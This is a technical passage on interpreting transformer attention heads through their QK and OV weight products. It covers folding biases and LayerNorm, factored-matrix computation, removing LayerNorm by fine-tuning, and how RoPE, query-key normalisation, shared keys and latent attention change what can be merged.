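Let $x$ now stand for the vector after centring and division, and let the matrices and biases be the folded ones. The score then has four terms:

$$
(W_Q x_i + b_Q)^\top (W_K x_j + b_K) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + b_Q^\top W_K x_j + x_i^\top W_Q^\top b_K + b_Q^\top b_K .
$$

The two terms that contain $b_K$ do not involve the source $x_j$, so they add the same number to the score of every source. Softmax cancels any number that is common to all the scores. Cordonnier and colleagues conclude that one can always drop the key bias without consequence. (RoPE breaks this rule, because it rotates the key bias by an angle that depends on the source's position.)

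The term $b_Q^\top W_K x_j$ remains, and it gives some sources a higher score whatever the destination is. The vector $W_K^\top b_Q$, of length $d_\text{model}$, describes it completely. An analysis of $W_{QK}$ alone omits this term. It can appear even in a model whose attention layers have no biases, because folding LayerNorm's $\beta$ creates a query bias of $W_Q\beta$. GPT-Neo is one such model, and TransformerLens gives it zero biases that the folding routine can then add to.

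To keep everything in one matrix, append a coordinate fixed at 1 to each normalised vector and append the bias to each weight matrix as an extra column. With $\tilde W_Q = [\,W_Q \;\; b_Q\,]$ and $\tilde W_K = [\,W_K \;\; b_K\,]$, the product holds all four terms as blocks:

$$
\tilde W_{QK} = \tilde W_Q^\top \tilde W_K =
\begin{bmatrix} W_{QK} & W_Q^\top b_K \\ b_Q^\top W_K & b_Q^\top b_K \end{bmatrix}.
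$$

This is exact, and the rank is still at most $d_\text{head}$. The 1 has to be inserted after the division by $\sigma$, since otherwise the biases would vary with each token's scale.

Go back to the small head without normalisation, and give it the biases $b_Q = (0,1)$ and $b_K = (1,0)$. The augmented product is

$$
\tilde W_{QK} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.
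$$

The destination $(1,1,0)$ becomes $(1,1,0,1)$. It scores 6 with itself and 2 with the earlier token $(1,0,1)$. Dropping the key bias lowers both scores by 1, to 5 and 1, so the attention weights do not change. Without either bias, the scores were 3 and 1. The query bias therefore doubles the gap from 2 to 4, and the weight on the earlier token falls from 0.20 to about 0.06.

### Value biases

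A value bias is simpler because attention weights sum to one. Averaging the values gives

$$
\sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_V x_j + b_V) = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j + b_V ,
$$

so the head adds $W_O b_V$ to every position of every text, wherever it attends. The layer adds up its heads, and their constants merge with its output bias:

$$
b_O' = b_O + \sum_h W_O^h\, b_V^h .
$$

After this, one can set every $b_V$ to zero. One cannot tell from the layer's output which head a constant came from. LayerNorm should be handled first, because its $\beta$ adds $W_V\beta$ to each value bias.

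Where these constants are kept affects experiments that delete a head by setting its output to zero. Before folding, this also removes the head's constant, whereas after folding the constant stays in the layer's bias. The two versions of the model, which otherwise give the same predictions, can therefore give different ones when someone intervenes.

### Computing without the large matrix

Once the weights are prepared, researchers can multiply out the products. For a single GPT-2 small head, each product is a $768 \times 768$ matrix that takes up only 2.4 megabytes. Memory becomes a problem when they extend the products to the vocabulary, because the table $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding and $W_U$ the unembedding, has a row and a column for every token.

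Elhage and colleagues recommend finding the narrowest point in such a chain and storing the result as two factors split there. In this chain the narrowest point lies between $W_O$ and $W_V$, where the vectors have only 64 entries. The factors are $A = W_U W_O$ and $B = W_V W_E$. For one head of this size and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the costs are as follows:

| | Full table $AB$ | Factors $A$ and $B$ |
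|---|---|---|
| Numbers to store | 2.5 billion | 6.4 million |
| Memory in 32-bit precision | 10 GB | 26 MB |
| Multiplications to form it | about 165 billion | about 4.9 billion |
| Side of the matrix for the eigenvalue calculation | 50,000 | 64 |

The full OV tables for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small would fill 1.44 terabytes. Computing a single row from the factors takes 3.2 million multiplications, so one can compute rows as needed.

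We can get the nonzero eigenvalues of the large matrix $AB$ from the much smaller matrix $BA$. Suppose $BAv = \lambda v$ for a nonzero $\lambda$. Multiplying both sides by $A$ gives $AB(Av) = \lambda (Av)$, so $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $AB$, with eigenvector $Av$. The remaining eigenvalues of $AB$ are all zero. The time to compute eigenvalues grows roughly with the cube of the matrix's side, and $50{,}000^3$ is almost 500 million times $64^3$. Forming $BA$ adds about 205 million multiplications, which is still far less work than computing the eigenvalues of $AB$ directly.

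For the small head without biases, the factors are $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$, and the reverse product is

$$
W_K W_Q^\top = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}.
$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, and those of the $3 \times 3$ matrix $W_{QK}$ are 1, 2 and 0. Both matrices have trace 3.

The same shortcut gives wrong answers for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The entries of $W_{QK}$ are 1, 2, 1 and zeros, so its norm is $\sqrt{6}$, while the norm of the small matrix is $\sqrt{5}$. Elhage and colleagues made this mistake in code that measured how heads feed one another, and later corrected the published diagram.

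The norm of the reverse product is not even a property of the head. If we change the factors as in the previous section, with $G = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$, the QK product stays the same but the reverse product becomes

$$
(G^{-\top} W_K)(G W_Q)^\top = G^{-\top}\,(W_K W_Q^\top)\, G^\top = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 2 \end{bmatrix}.
$$

The eigenvalues are still 1 and 2, but the norm is now $\sqrt{14}$. A correct formula that also uses only small matrices is

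$$
\lVert AB \rVert_F^2 = \text{tr}\left[(A^\top A)(B B^\top)\right].
$$

For the small head, $A^\top A = \text{diag}(2,1)$ and $BB^\top = \text{diag}(1,4)$. The trace of their product is $2 + 4 = 6$, as expected.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) needs a little more work. It writes a matrix as $U S V^\top$, where the columns of $V$ and $U$ are the perpendicular input and output directions, scaled to length 1, and the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the singular values. A QR factorisation splits a tall matrix into one with perpendicular unit columns and a small square one. Applying it to both factors gives

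$$
A = Q_A R_A, \qquad B^\top = Q_B R_B, \qquad AB = Q_A\,(R_A R_B^\top)\, Q_B^\top .
$$

The matrix in brackets is only $d_\text{head} \times d_\text{head}$. Its singular values are those of $AB$, and multiplying its singular vectors by $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ gives the singular vectors of $AB$. In the small head, $R_A = \text{diag}(\sqrt2, 1)$ and $R_B = \text{diag}(1,2)$, so the singular values are $\sqrt 2$ and 2. Their squares again add up to 6.

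TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix* class stores a product as two factors and can compute the product's eigenvalues, norm and SVD without forming the full matrix. It computes the norm from the singular values, which avoids the error above. It can also multiply out the full product, with a warning about the time and GPU memory this takes.

### Rewriting the factors from the SVD

Everything so far works with whatever factors training produced. Because many pairs of factors give the same product, one can also replace them with a standard pair. TransformerLens has a function for this called `refactor_factored_attn_matrices`. With column vectors, and with a separate SVD $USV^\top$ for each product, the new factors are

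$$
W_{OV} = USV^\top: \quad W_O = U, \quad W_V = S V^\top ; \qquad\qquad
W_{QK} = USV^\top: \quad W_Q = \sqrt{S}\, U^\top, \quad W_K = \sqrt{S}\, V^\top .
$$

In the library's row-vector convention, the same choice is $W_V = US$, $W_O = V^\top$, $W_Q = U\sqrt S$ and $W_K = V\sqrt S$. The new $W_O$ preserves lengths, so a head's averaged value vector has the same length as the head's output. Queries and keys have no such obvious asymmetry, so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ each include the square root of the singular values.

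For the small head this gives

$$
W_Q = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1.414 & 0 \\ 0.841 & 0 & 0.841 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad
W_K = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1.414 & 0 \\ 1.189 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.
$$

The destination $(1,1,0)$ has the query $(1.414, 0.841)$, the source $(1,0,1)$ has the key $(0, 1.189)$, and the score is 1 as before. When the singular values all differ, the only choice left is whether to flip the signs of both rows in each matching pair.

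On the query-key side, the function appends the biases to the weights as an extra coordinate, decomposes the augmented matrix, and then separates the weights and biases again. The resulting directions are perpendicular in the augmented space, so the rows of the new $W_Q$ may not be perpendicular once the extra coordinate is removed. Even the key bias, which has no effect on attention, can change the directions of these rows. Setting the key bias to zero before the decomposition prevents this.

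TransformerLens's developers label the function experimental and leave it off by default. They hope some factorisations are more interpretable than others, and describe this one as an attempt to find such a factorisation. The new factors add no information about the head, because the SVD of the product already contains everything they show. The function is useful mainly for software that expects four separate matrices.

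### Removing the division by fine-tuning

These steps leave the division by $\sigma$ outside the products. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that people could train models with batch normalisation instead. Its mean and variance are fixed after training, so it can be folded completely into the weights. However, it performs worse than LayerNorm in language models, and gradually adapting a trained model to work without the division has had more success.

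The obvious shortcut is to replace $\sigma$ with its average, since it varies little between texts except at the first token and at end-of-text markers. Heimersheim (2024) tried this on GPT-2 small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. When every $\sigma$ was frozen at once, the model broke and did not recover. Its cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, rose from about 3 and either stayed far above 20 or became NaN (not a number).

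Heimersheim successfully froze the LayerNorm layers one at a time, with some training after each. He treated the input to queries and keys separately from the input to values, which was more sensitive. The first position and the end-of-text markers had their own constant until near the end of the run, which took about two hours on one GPU and used roughly 500 million tokens. The best model reached a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, against 2.966 for a GPT-2 small fine-tuned in the same way with LayerNorm intact. On The Pile, another collection, the best model's loss was 2.900, against 2.850 with LayerNorm. By Heimersheim's rough estimate from scaling laws, a gap of 0.05 is like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

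Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a loss term that pushes the standard deviations at different positions towards one another. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, replaced the layer-by-layer schedule with a single dial $g$ that falls smoothly from 1 to 0:

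$$
\beta + g\, D_\gamma \frac{Cx}{\sigma(x)} + (1-g)\, c\, D_{\tilde\gamma}\, C x .
$$

Here $c$ is a constant for each layer, estimated from the data just before $g$ starts to fall, and $\tilde\gamma$ is a second set of gains. At $g = 0$ the division is gone, and the query matrix folds exactly to $c\, W_Q D_{\tilde\gamma} C$. The losses on OpenWebText are:

| GPT-2 size | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm intact | All removed (Baroni and colleagues) | All but the final one removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) | All removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
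|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

The average increase in loss is small, at most 0.07 in this table, though longer fine-tuning did not eliminate it for Baroni and colleagues. The averages can also hide rare failures. On The Pile, their XL model had a mean loss of 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences, while its median loss was 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original. The XL models of Kanavalau and colleagues scored 2.53 and 2.65 on the same data, so this failure is avoidable.

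The normalisation just before the unembedding makes the logits independent of the length of the last residual-stream vector. Without it, a model can lower its loss on tokens it already predicts correctly just by making that vector longer, and Kanavalau and colleagues saw logits grow rapidly in small models trained this way. An extra loss term that holds the length near a fixed target mostly prevented this. Keeping the final normalisation makes heads only slightly harder to read, because the QK and OV products inside the model are still free of the division and a scalar remains only at the step to the logits.

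It is less clear whether the weights became easier to read. Baroni and colleagues tested two attribution methods. The first, direct logit attribution, estimates how much a component adds to a logit, using the $\sigma$ recorded during the run. Measuring the true direct effect requires removing the component and recomputing $\sigma$. For the heads of GPT-2 small, the estimates were off by 49% of the average effect size. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was necessarily zero because the two calculations are the same without $\sigma$. The second method, attribution patching, uses gradients to approximate the effect of swapping in activations from another text. It did not improve at all, which suggests that other nonlinearities cause its errors.

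Neither test involves reading a QK or OV product. For reading these products, the benefit of removal is algebraic, since scores then depend on the raw stream vectors with no per-token scalar, and paths through different layers become comparable. An analyst can also get exact scores for a particular text from an ordinary model by recording each $\sigma$ and dividing by it, so removal helps mostly with claims about weights that are supposed to hold for every text.

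The resulting model also differs from the original. In GPT-2 medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the share of heads giving the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. The model became more confident in its predictions, and some neurons that had regulated confidence through the final LayerNorm stopped having any effect. Heimersheim did not know whether findings about a model without LayerNorm would transfer to the original. Because attention changed, I think a QK reading from the modified model needs checking in the original before anyone relies on it. All these experiments used GPT-2 or smaller models, so they do not show whether the method works on the much larger models of 2026.

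### Checking the prepared weights

Folding and refactoring should leave a model's log-probabilities unchanged, apart from rounding. The simplest test is to compare the log-probabilities for a few texts before the first step and after each one. A model fine-tuned to do without LayerNorm will fail this test because it is a different model. Logits are worse for this comparison because TransformerLens also centres the unembedding by default, which shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount without changing the probabilities. When a combination of steps fails, testing each step separately shows which one causes the failure. TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.benchmarks.granular_weight_processing` module automates this, but skips the SVD refactoring unless the user asks for it.

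Matching log-probabilities before and after folding confirm the folded weights, but they don't test the products, because the model never uses those when it runs. A transposed $W_{QK}$ would therefore go unnoticed. To catch it, one can compute scores from the augmented product using the normalised vectors from a real run, divide them by $\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$, apply the mask and softmax, and check that the result matches the model's own attention pattern. Comparing patterns is safer than comparing raw scores, because dropping the key bias changes the scores but not the pattern.

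Rounding error can make a correct procedure look wrong. Rounding a number to bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models, changes it by up to 0.4%, compared with about 0.000006% for 32-bit floats. Folding multiplies weights by gains, and rounding after that multiplication gives different numbers from rounding before it. Folding and testing are best done in 32-bit precision, and the weights can be converted afterwards if memory is limited.

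TransformerLens runs the folding code when it loads a model, so many users will never run it themselves. According to the early-2026 documentation of *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the standard loader uses 32-bit floats, folds LayerNorm and the value biases, and centres both the writing weights and the unembedding. The loaded $W_Q$ therefore differs from the one in the checkpoint, and anyone comparing numbers with another paper needs to know which version that paper used. A second loader, `from_pretrained_no_processing`, turns all of these steps off. None of the default steps moves the query bias into the QK product, so users still have to compute the preference for certain sources, $W_K^\top b_Q$, separately.

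## Rotary positions, query-key normalisation and shared or compressed keys

In GPT-2, once the weights are prepared, $W_Q^\top$ multiplies $W_K$ directly, so each head has a single QK product. Most newer open models insert a position-dependent rotation between the two matrices, and some also divide each query and key by its own length. Others build the keys of several heads from the same matrices. Nearly all of these changes affect only the query-key side.

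### One matrix for each distance

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) splits a head's queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair $m$ turns by $\theta_m = b^{-2m/d_\text{head}}$ radians per token, where $m$ starts at 0 and the base $b$ is usually 10,000. With that base, the first pair turns by 1 radian per token and the last by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian.

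Let $R(t)$ be the block-diagonal matrix that performs all these rotations for position $t$. Undoing a rotation by $i$ steps and applying one of $j$ steps leaves a rotation of $j-i$ steps, so

$$
(R(i)\,W_Q x_i)^\top (R(j)\,W_K x_j) = x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top R(j-i)\, W_K\, x_j .
$$

The head has a different QK product for each offset $\delta = j-i$, given by $W_{QK}(\delta) = W_Q^\top R(\delta) W_K$. A model with an 8,192-token context has 8,192 such matrices per head. Multiplying $W_Q^\top W_K$ as if RoPE were absent gives $W_{QK}(0)$, which determines only the score between a token and itself.

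Take a two-dimensional head in which $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both the identity and the rotation is 1 radian per token. Two identical unit vectors at distance $n$ score $\cos n$:

| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical vectors | 1 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| Opposite vectors | −1 | −0.54 | 0.42 | 0.99 | −0.96 |

The head gives a higher score to a matching vector at distance 0 and to an opposite one at distance 3. The small head from the earlier sections also has one pair of coordinates. With the same rotation, the destination $(1,1,0)$ still scores 3 with itself. If the token $(1,0,1)$ comes immediately before it, the rotation lowers that token's score from 1 to −0.30 and its attention weight from 0.20 to 0.09.

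The family is simpler than the number of matrices suggests. A rotation by an angle $\alpha$ equals $\cos\alpha\, I + \sin\alpha\, J$, where $J$ is a quarter turn. If $W_{Q,m}$ and $W_{K,m}$ are the two rows of each matrix that belong to pair $m$, then

$$
W_{QK}(\delta) = \sum_m \left[\cos(\delta\theta_m)\, W_{Q,m}^\top W_{K,m} + \sin(\delta\theta_m)\, W_{Q,m}^\top J\, W_{K,m}\right].
$$

The matrices on the right do not depend on the distance. For a head of dimension 128 there are 128 of them, each of rank at most 2, and they determine the scores at every distance. The small head has two:

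$$
\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\begin{bmatrix} 0 & -2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.
$$

The first is the familiar QK product. The second has no effect at distance 0.

This calculation must pair the coordinates the way the model does. Some software pairs neighbouring coordinates, and some pairs each coordinate with the one half the rotary width away. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, had to reorder the coordinates of DeepSeek-V2-Lite to match those of other models. The wrong pairing gives correct scores at distance 0 and wrong ones elsewhere, so a test that only scores tokens against themselves will miss the error.

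*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) rewrites RoPE scores by moving the rotation into the embeddings. The query and key matrices then depend on position, so there is still no single combined matrix for all positions.

### Getting a readable matrix out of the family

The simplest choice is to fix an offset. For a head that attends to the previous token, $W_{QK}(-1)$ is the natural matrix to read. It is exact for that distance but may be badly wrong for others.

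If the preferred distance is unknown, one can scan the offsets. Jonasson does this cheaply by replacing all the queries in a text with their mean $\bar q$ and all the keys with their mean $\bar k$. The contribution of pair $m$ at distance $p$ is then

$$
\lVert \bar q_m\rVert\, \lVert \bar k_m\rVert \cos(\phi_m + \theta_m p),
$$

where $\phi_m$ is the angle between the two means at distance 0. In one head of Phi-1, a small language model, the sum of these curves recovered the head's focus on the nearest few tokens. The method requires running the model, and the averages hide differences in content. They also miss tokens whose keys are far from the mean, which in this head included two attention sinks (tokens that attract a large share of the attention from many positions).

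Averaging $W_{QK}(\delta)$ over many offsets gives a single matrix without running the model. Over the first 1,000 distances, averaging shrinks the fastest pair to less than 0.3% of its strength and leaves the slowest pair almost intact. The average therefore mainly keeps the slow pairs. It summarises a head that attends by position poorly, because the average of the small head's matrices is almost zero even though the head has clear preferences at every distance.

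One can also separate out the slow pairs by summing $W_{Q,m}^\top W_{K,m}$ over only the pairs that barely turn within the distances of interest. In a head of dimension 128, 11 of the 64 pairs turn by less than half a radian over 1,000 tokens when the base is 10,000, compared with 26 for Llama 3's base of 500,000. The sum is an approximation with a known error, since each pair's angle at each distance is known in advance.

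Some designs make the separation exact. Phi-1 rotates only 32 of its 64 query and key coordinates, so the other 32 have an ordinary QK product that one can add to the rotary family. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, propose leaving the slowest-rotating coordinate pairs unrotated and report better performance in 2-billion-parameter models.

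### What trained models do with fast and slow pairs

Barbero and colleagues show that RoPE does not generally make scores decay with distance, although this is a common justification for using it. For any query and any chosen distance, they can construct a key that gets the most attention at exactly that distance. For queries and keys with independent Gaussian entries, the expected score is zero at every distance. If scores did generally decay, the other matrices in the family would be weaker versions of $W_{QK}(0)$, and it might be a reasonable stand-in for them all.

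They then measured the length of each pair's component in the queries and keys of Gemma 7B, averaged over ten Shakespeare quotations. The product of the two lengths limits how much a pair can add to a score. On average, the slowest pairs had by far the largest components, though the first and last layers also made some use of fast pairs. Two heads in the first layer that stood out for using fast pairs attended mainly by relative position. Value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, were not concentrated in particular coordinates. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were consistent with these.

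Large components do not necessarily matter for behaviour. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, tested this by deleting coordinates. They gave three models questions with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. In heads that place much of their attention on the documents, they set either the fastest or the slowest query coordinates to zero. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

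| Model | No deletion | Fastest 16 | Fastest 32 | Slowest 16 | Slowest 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.09 | 54.95 | 53.39 | 27.70 | 15.18 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 56.66 | 56.86 | 56.90 | 46.15 | 36.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.72 | 61.31 | 56.53 | 19.91 | 0.58 |

This is good evidence that, in heads that retrieve information from far away, a QK reading can ignore the fastest quarter of the coordinates. Llama 3.1 slows its slowest pairs by a factor of 8 beyond what its base gives, so its slowest 32 coordinates turn by less than 0.01 radians per 1,000 tokens, and a fixed matrix describes them well. The 64 coordinates in between were never deleted on their own, and many of them turn too far for a fixed matrix. The experiment also gives little evidence about heads that attend to nearby tokens. When the answer was in the last document, closest to the question, deleting the slowest 16 coordinates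 did not hurt Llama or OLMo much, though Qwen's accuracy fell from 58.61 to 19.51.

Slow pairs don't always carry content either. Jonasson found that the largest components in Phi-1 are in pairs that never complete a full turn within the model's 2,048-token context. In the head he examined most closely, one such pair lowered the score of nearly every token, by about 35 at distance 0 for the average query and key. Of more than 800 tokens, only the end-of-text marker and the first line break got a positive contribution from this pair, and they became the head's attention sinks. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Llama 2 7B have similar pairs. If an analyst keeps only the slow pairs, the strongest direction in the result may therefore separate sinks from all other tokens.

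### Fewer interchangeable factors

RoPE also limits which changes to the separate matrices leave a head's behaviour the same. Replacing $W_Q$ by $G W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $G^{-\top} W_K$ preserves the scores only if

$$
G^\top R(\delta)\, G^{-\top} = R(\delta) \quad \text{for every offset } \delta,
$$

which means that $G^\top$ must commute with every rotation. Yao and colleagues work out which matrices do. Treat each pair of coordinates as one complex number, so that RoPE multiplies pair $m$ by $e^{i\delta\theta_m}$. A matrix that moved part of one pair into another would have to keep in step with two rotations at different speeds, so if the speeds differ that part must be zero. Within a pair, the only invertible matrices that commute with rotations are rotations combined with a positive scaling. A reflection fails because it reverses the direction of turning.

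For a head of dimension 128, this leaves 128 free parameters instead of 16,384. If several pairs rotated at the same speed, $G$ could also mix them.

For each pair, the angle between a query and a key and the product of their lengths are now properties of the head. The separate lengths are not, because doubling a pair's query and halving its key leaves the attention scores unchanged. The tilt towards slow pairs in Gemma 7B appears in both the queries and the keys, so this rescaling cannot explain it.

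The change $G = \text{diag}(10, 0.1)$ was harmless for the small head without RoPE, but it alters the head with RoPE. At distance 1, the score of $(1,1,0)$ with $(1,0,1)$ changes from −0.30 to 0.53. Replacing $W_Q$ and $W_K$ with factors from the SVD of $W_Q^\top W_K$ also generally breaks a RoPE model, because the new factors mix coordinates from different pairs.

### Queries and keys of fixed length

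*Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, as a 2020 paper of that title calls the method, rescales each head's queries and keys to a standard length before the dot product. Its purpose in large models is to stop scores from growing until training becomes unstable. Current versions use RMSNorm with learned gains. Write $D_q$ and $D_k$ for the diagonal matrices of gains. Dividing a vector by its root mean square is the same as dividing it by its length and multiplying by $\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$. After the usual division by $\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$, the score is therefore

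$$
s_{ij} = \sqrt{d_\text{head}}\; \frac{x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top D_q D_k W_K\, x_j}{\lVert W_Q x_i\rVert\, \lVert W_K x_j\rVert},
$$

leaving out RoPE and the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The gains fold into the weights, as Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, point out, but one scalar remains for each query and one for each key. As with LayerNorm's $\sigma$, only the scalars on the source side can change which source ranks first.

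The lengths depend on $W_Q^\top W_Q$ and $W_K^\top W_K$, and the QK product does not determine either. Two heads with the same product can therefore attend differently. Give the small head this normalisation, with all gains 1 and no RoPE, and let the destination $(1,1,0)$ choose between itself and $(1,0,1)$:

| | No normalisation | Normalised, original factors | Normalised, $G = \text{diag}(10, 0.1)$ |
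|---|---|---|---|
| Score with itself | 2.12 | 1.34 | 0.02 |
| Score with the earlier token | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Weight on the earlier token | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

All three columns have the same $W_{QK}$, but the last column has the opposite preference. The size of $W_{QK}$ also no longer indicates how sharply a head attends, because doubling $W_Q$ doubles every entry of $W_{QK}$ and leaves attention unchanged.

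Reading such a head requires either $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as well as their product, or the lengths recorded during a run. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) proves that, with normalisation and no biases, rescaling a token's vector by any positive number leaves its scores unchanged. The per-token division left over from the RMSNorm before the layer therefore cancels out of the scores and can be ignored when reading the head. The paper treats this invariance as a loss of information and proposes an alternative that keeps scores bounded without discarding the vector's magnitude.

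Qwen3 and Gemma 3, two families of open models from 2025, normalise each head separately. Other models compute one length for the queries of all the heads in a layer, and another for the keys. *SwiftQK* (2026) attributes this layerwise form to several recent open model series, and *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) discusses it for Molmo2-O, a vision-language model. With a shared length, a head whose queries are small compared with those of the other heads in the layer gets compressed scores. Its attention then depends on the other heads' query and key matrices, so an analyst cannot compute it from that head's weights alone.

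QK-Clip, a different remedy for runaway scores, still allows the query and key weights to be merged. It shrinks these weights during training whenever the largest score passes a threshold, and the finished model computes scores in the ordinary way. Han and colleagues compared QK-Clip with normalisation in models with 400 million parameters, and normalisation gave a higher average accuracy (46.33 against 44.75). They do not claim that the advantage holds for much larger models.

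### Keys that several heads share

In grouped-query attention, the products of head $h$ contain the key and value matrices that its whole group $g$ shares:

$$
W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^g, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^g .
$$

When heads share a key matrix, merging works as before, apart from the rotation if the model also uses RoPE. However, a pattern that appears in several of these heads may not be independent evidence from each one. The third column of the small head's QK product is zero because $W_K$ ignores the source's third coordinate, so any other head that shares this $W_K$ also has a zero third column, whatever its queries are.

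In Llama 3 8B, four query heads of dimension 128 share each key matrix. Together they can respond to at most 128 directions of the source, whereas four heads with separate key matrices could respond to up to 512. If all four QK products single out the same kind of source token, the shared key matrix may account for much of the agreement. The shared value matrix may likewise account for agreement on the source side of their OV products. Agreement on the destination side, or between heads in different groups, is better evidence that the model has learned the same thing more than once.

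### Keys compressed into a latent vector

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention goes further. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines it, a matrix $W_D$ first compresses each token's vector into a short latent vector $c_j = W_D x_j$, which all the heads share. Each head then expands the latent vector into its own key $W_{UK}^h c_j$ and value $W_{UV}^h c_j$. Setting position aside, the two products are

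$$
W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^\top W_{UK}^h W_D, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_{UV}^h W_D .
$$

The model can store just the latent vector $c_j$ of each earlier token. When a new token arrives, the software multiplies its query by $(W_{UK}^h)^\top$ and takes the dot product with each stored $c_j$, without rebuilding the keys. McCormick's *Reframing Attention* describes this as merging the key expansion into $W_Q$ and the value expansion into $W_O$. Running models rarely use partly merged matrices, but merging is worthwhile here because the latent vector is much smaller than the full set of keys and values.

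Ordinary RoPE would prevent this. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) shows the rotation landing between the query matrix and the expansion matrix, as $(W_Q^h)^\top R(j-i)\, W_{UK}^h W_D$. The software would then need a different merged query for every distance. DeepSeek-V2 instead added a separate set of rotary queries for each head and one rotary key for all the heads. The score before scaling is the sum of two parts:

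$$
x_i^\top (W_Q^h)^\top W_{UK}^h W_D\, x_j \;+\; x_i^\top (W_{QR}^h)^\top R(j-i)\, W_{KR}\, x_j .
$$

This makes interpretation easier, because the content part is a single fixed matrix for all distances. In DeepSeek-V2, the rotary part is half as wide as the content part. It could carry content as well as position, since its slow pairs barely turn over short distances.

DeepSeek's published code also applies RMSNorm to the latent vector, which multiplies both the content product and the OV product by one scalar per source token. Every head in the layer reads the same latent vector, so the earlier warning about groups applies to the whole layer. Han and colleagues give the vector's length as 512 in a layer of DeepSeek-V3's width, so the content keys and values of all the heads together depend on at most 512 directions of the residual stream. Han and colleagues also show that key normalisation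 is compatible with this design, though it requires storing one extra scalar per token and key group.

Latent attention has spread beyond DeepSeek, and *Leyline* (2026) lists GLM-4.7-Flash and Moonlight-16B-A3B among the models that use it. DeepSeek itself has since changed its design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes layers that compress stored entries along the text, so a score may belong to a group of tokens rather than a single one. The model also keeps several residual vectors per token and mixes them with weights that depend on the input. A head's matrices still apply to the mixture it receives, but no fixed matrix connects those matrices to the stored vectors. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) builds the long-range keys and values for the second half of its layers from the output of the first half. In those layers, a long-range QK product compares destination and source directions from different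 depths of the network rather than within one stream.

### Values, and a design that rotates them

RoPE and query-key normalisation do not change $W_{OV}$, and shared or compressed keys only change how its value factor is built. The OV product is therefore safer to read than the QK product in most current models. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) considers an exception, a variant that normalises the values along with the queries and keys. Each message is then multiplied by a scalar that depends on $W_V$ separately from the product $W_{OV}$.

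Rotary value embeddings change the OV product more deeply. García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, rotate each value by its own position, take the weighted sum, and rotate the result back by the destination's position. The message from a source at offset $\delta$ then goes through

$$
W_{OV}(\delta) = W_O R(\delta) W_V .
$$

Suppose a two-dimensional head has identity matrices for $W_O$ and $W_V$ and a rotation of 1 radian per token. It copies a vector exactly at distance 0 but writes almost the opposite vector at distance 3. Distance now affects both where the head attends and what it writes, so the usual separation between the two also weakens. One can still expand the family into fixed matrices for each pair, as with the QK products.

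García-Castellanos and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with and without the change. At 354 million parameters, it lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 15.64 to 15.52 at the training length, and the gains were much larger on texts longer than those in training. These models are small, but DeepSeek-V4 already uses the same operation at scale, though the researchers note that it does so for a different reason. Its keys also serve as values, so rotating the keys rotates the values too, and the model has to rotate the output back.

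### What merges exactly in each design

| Design | Query-key side | Output-value side |
|---|---|---|
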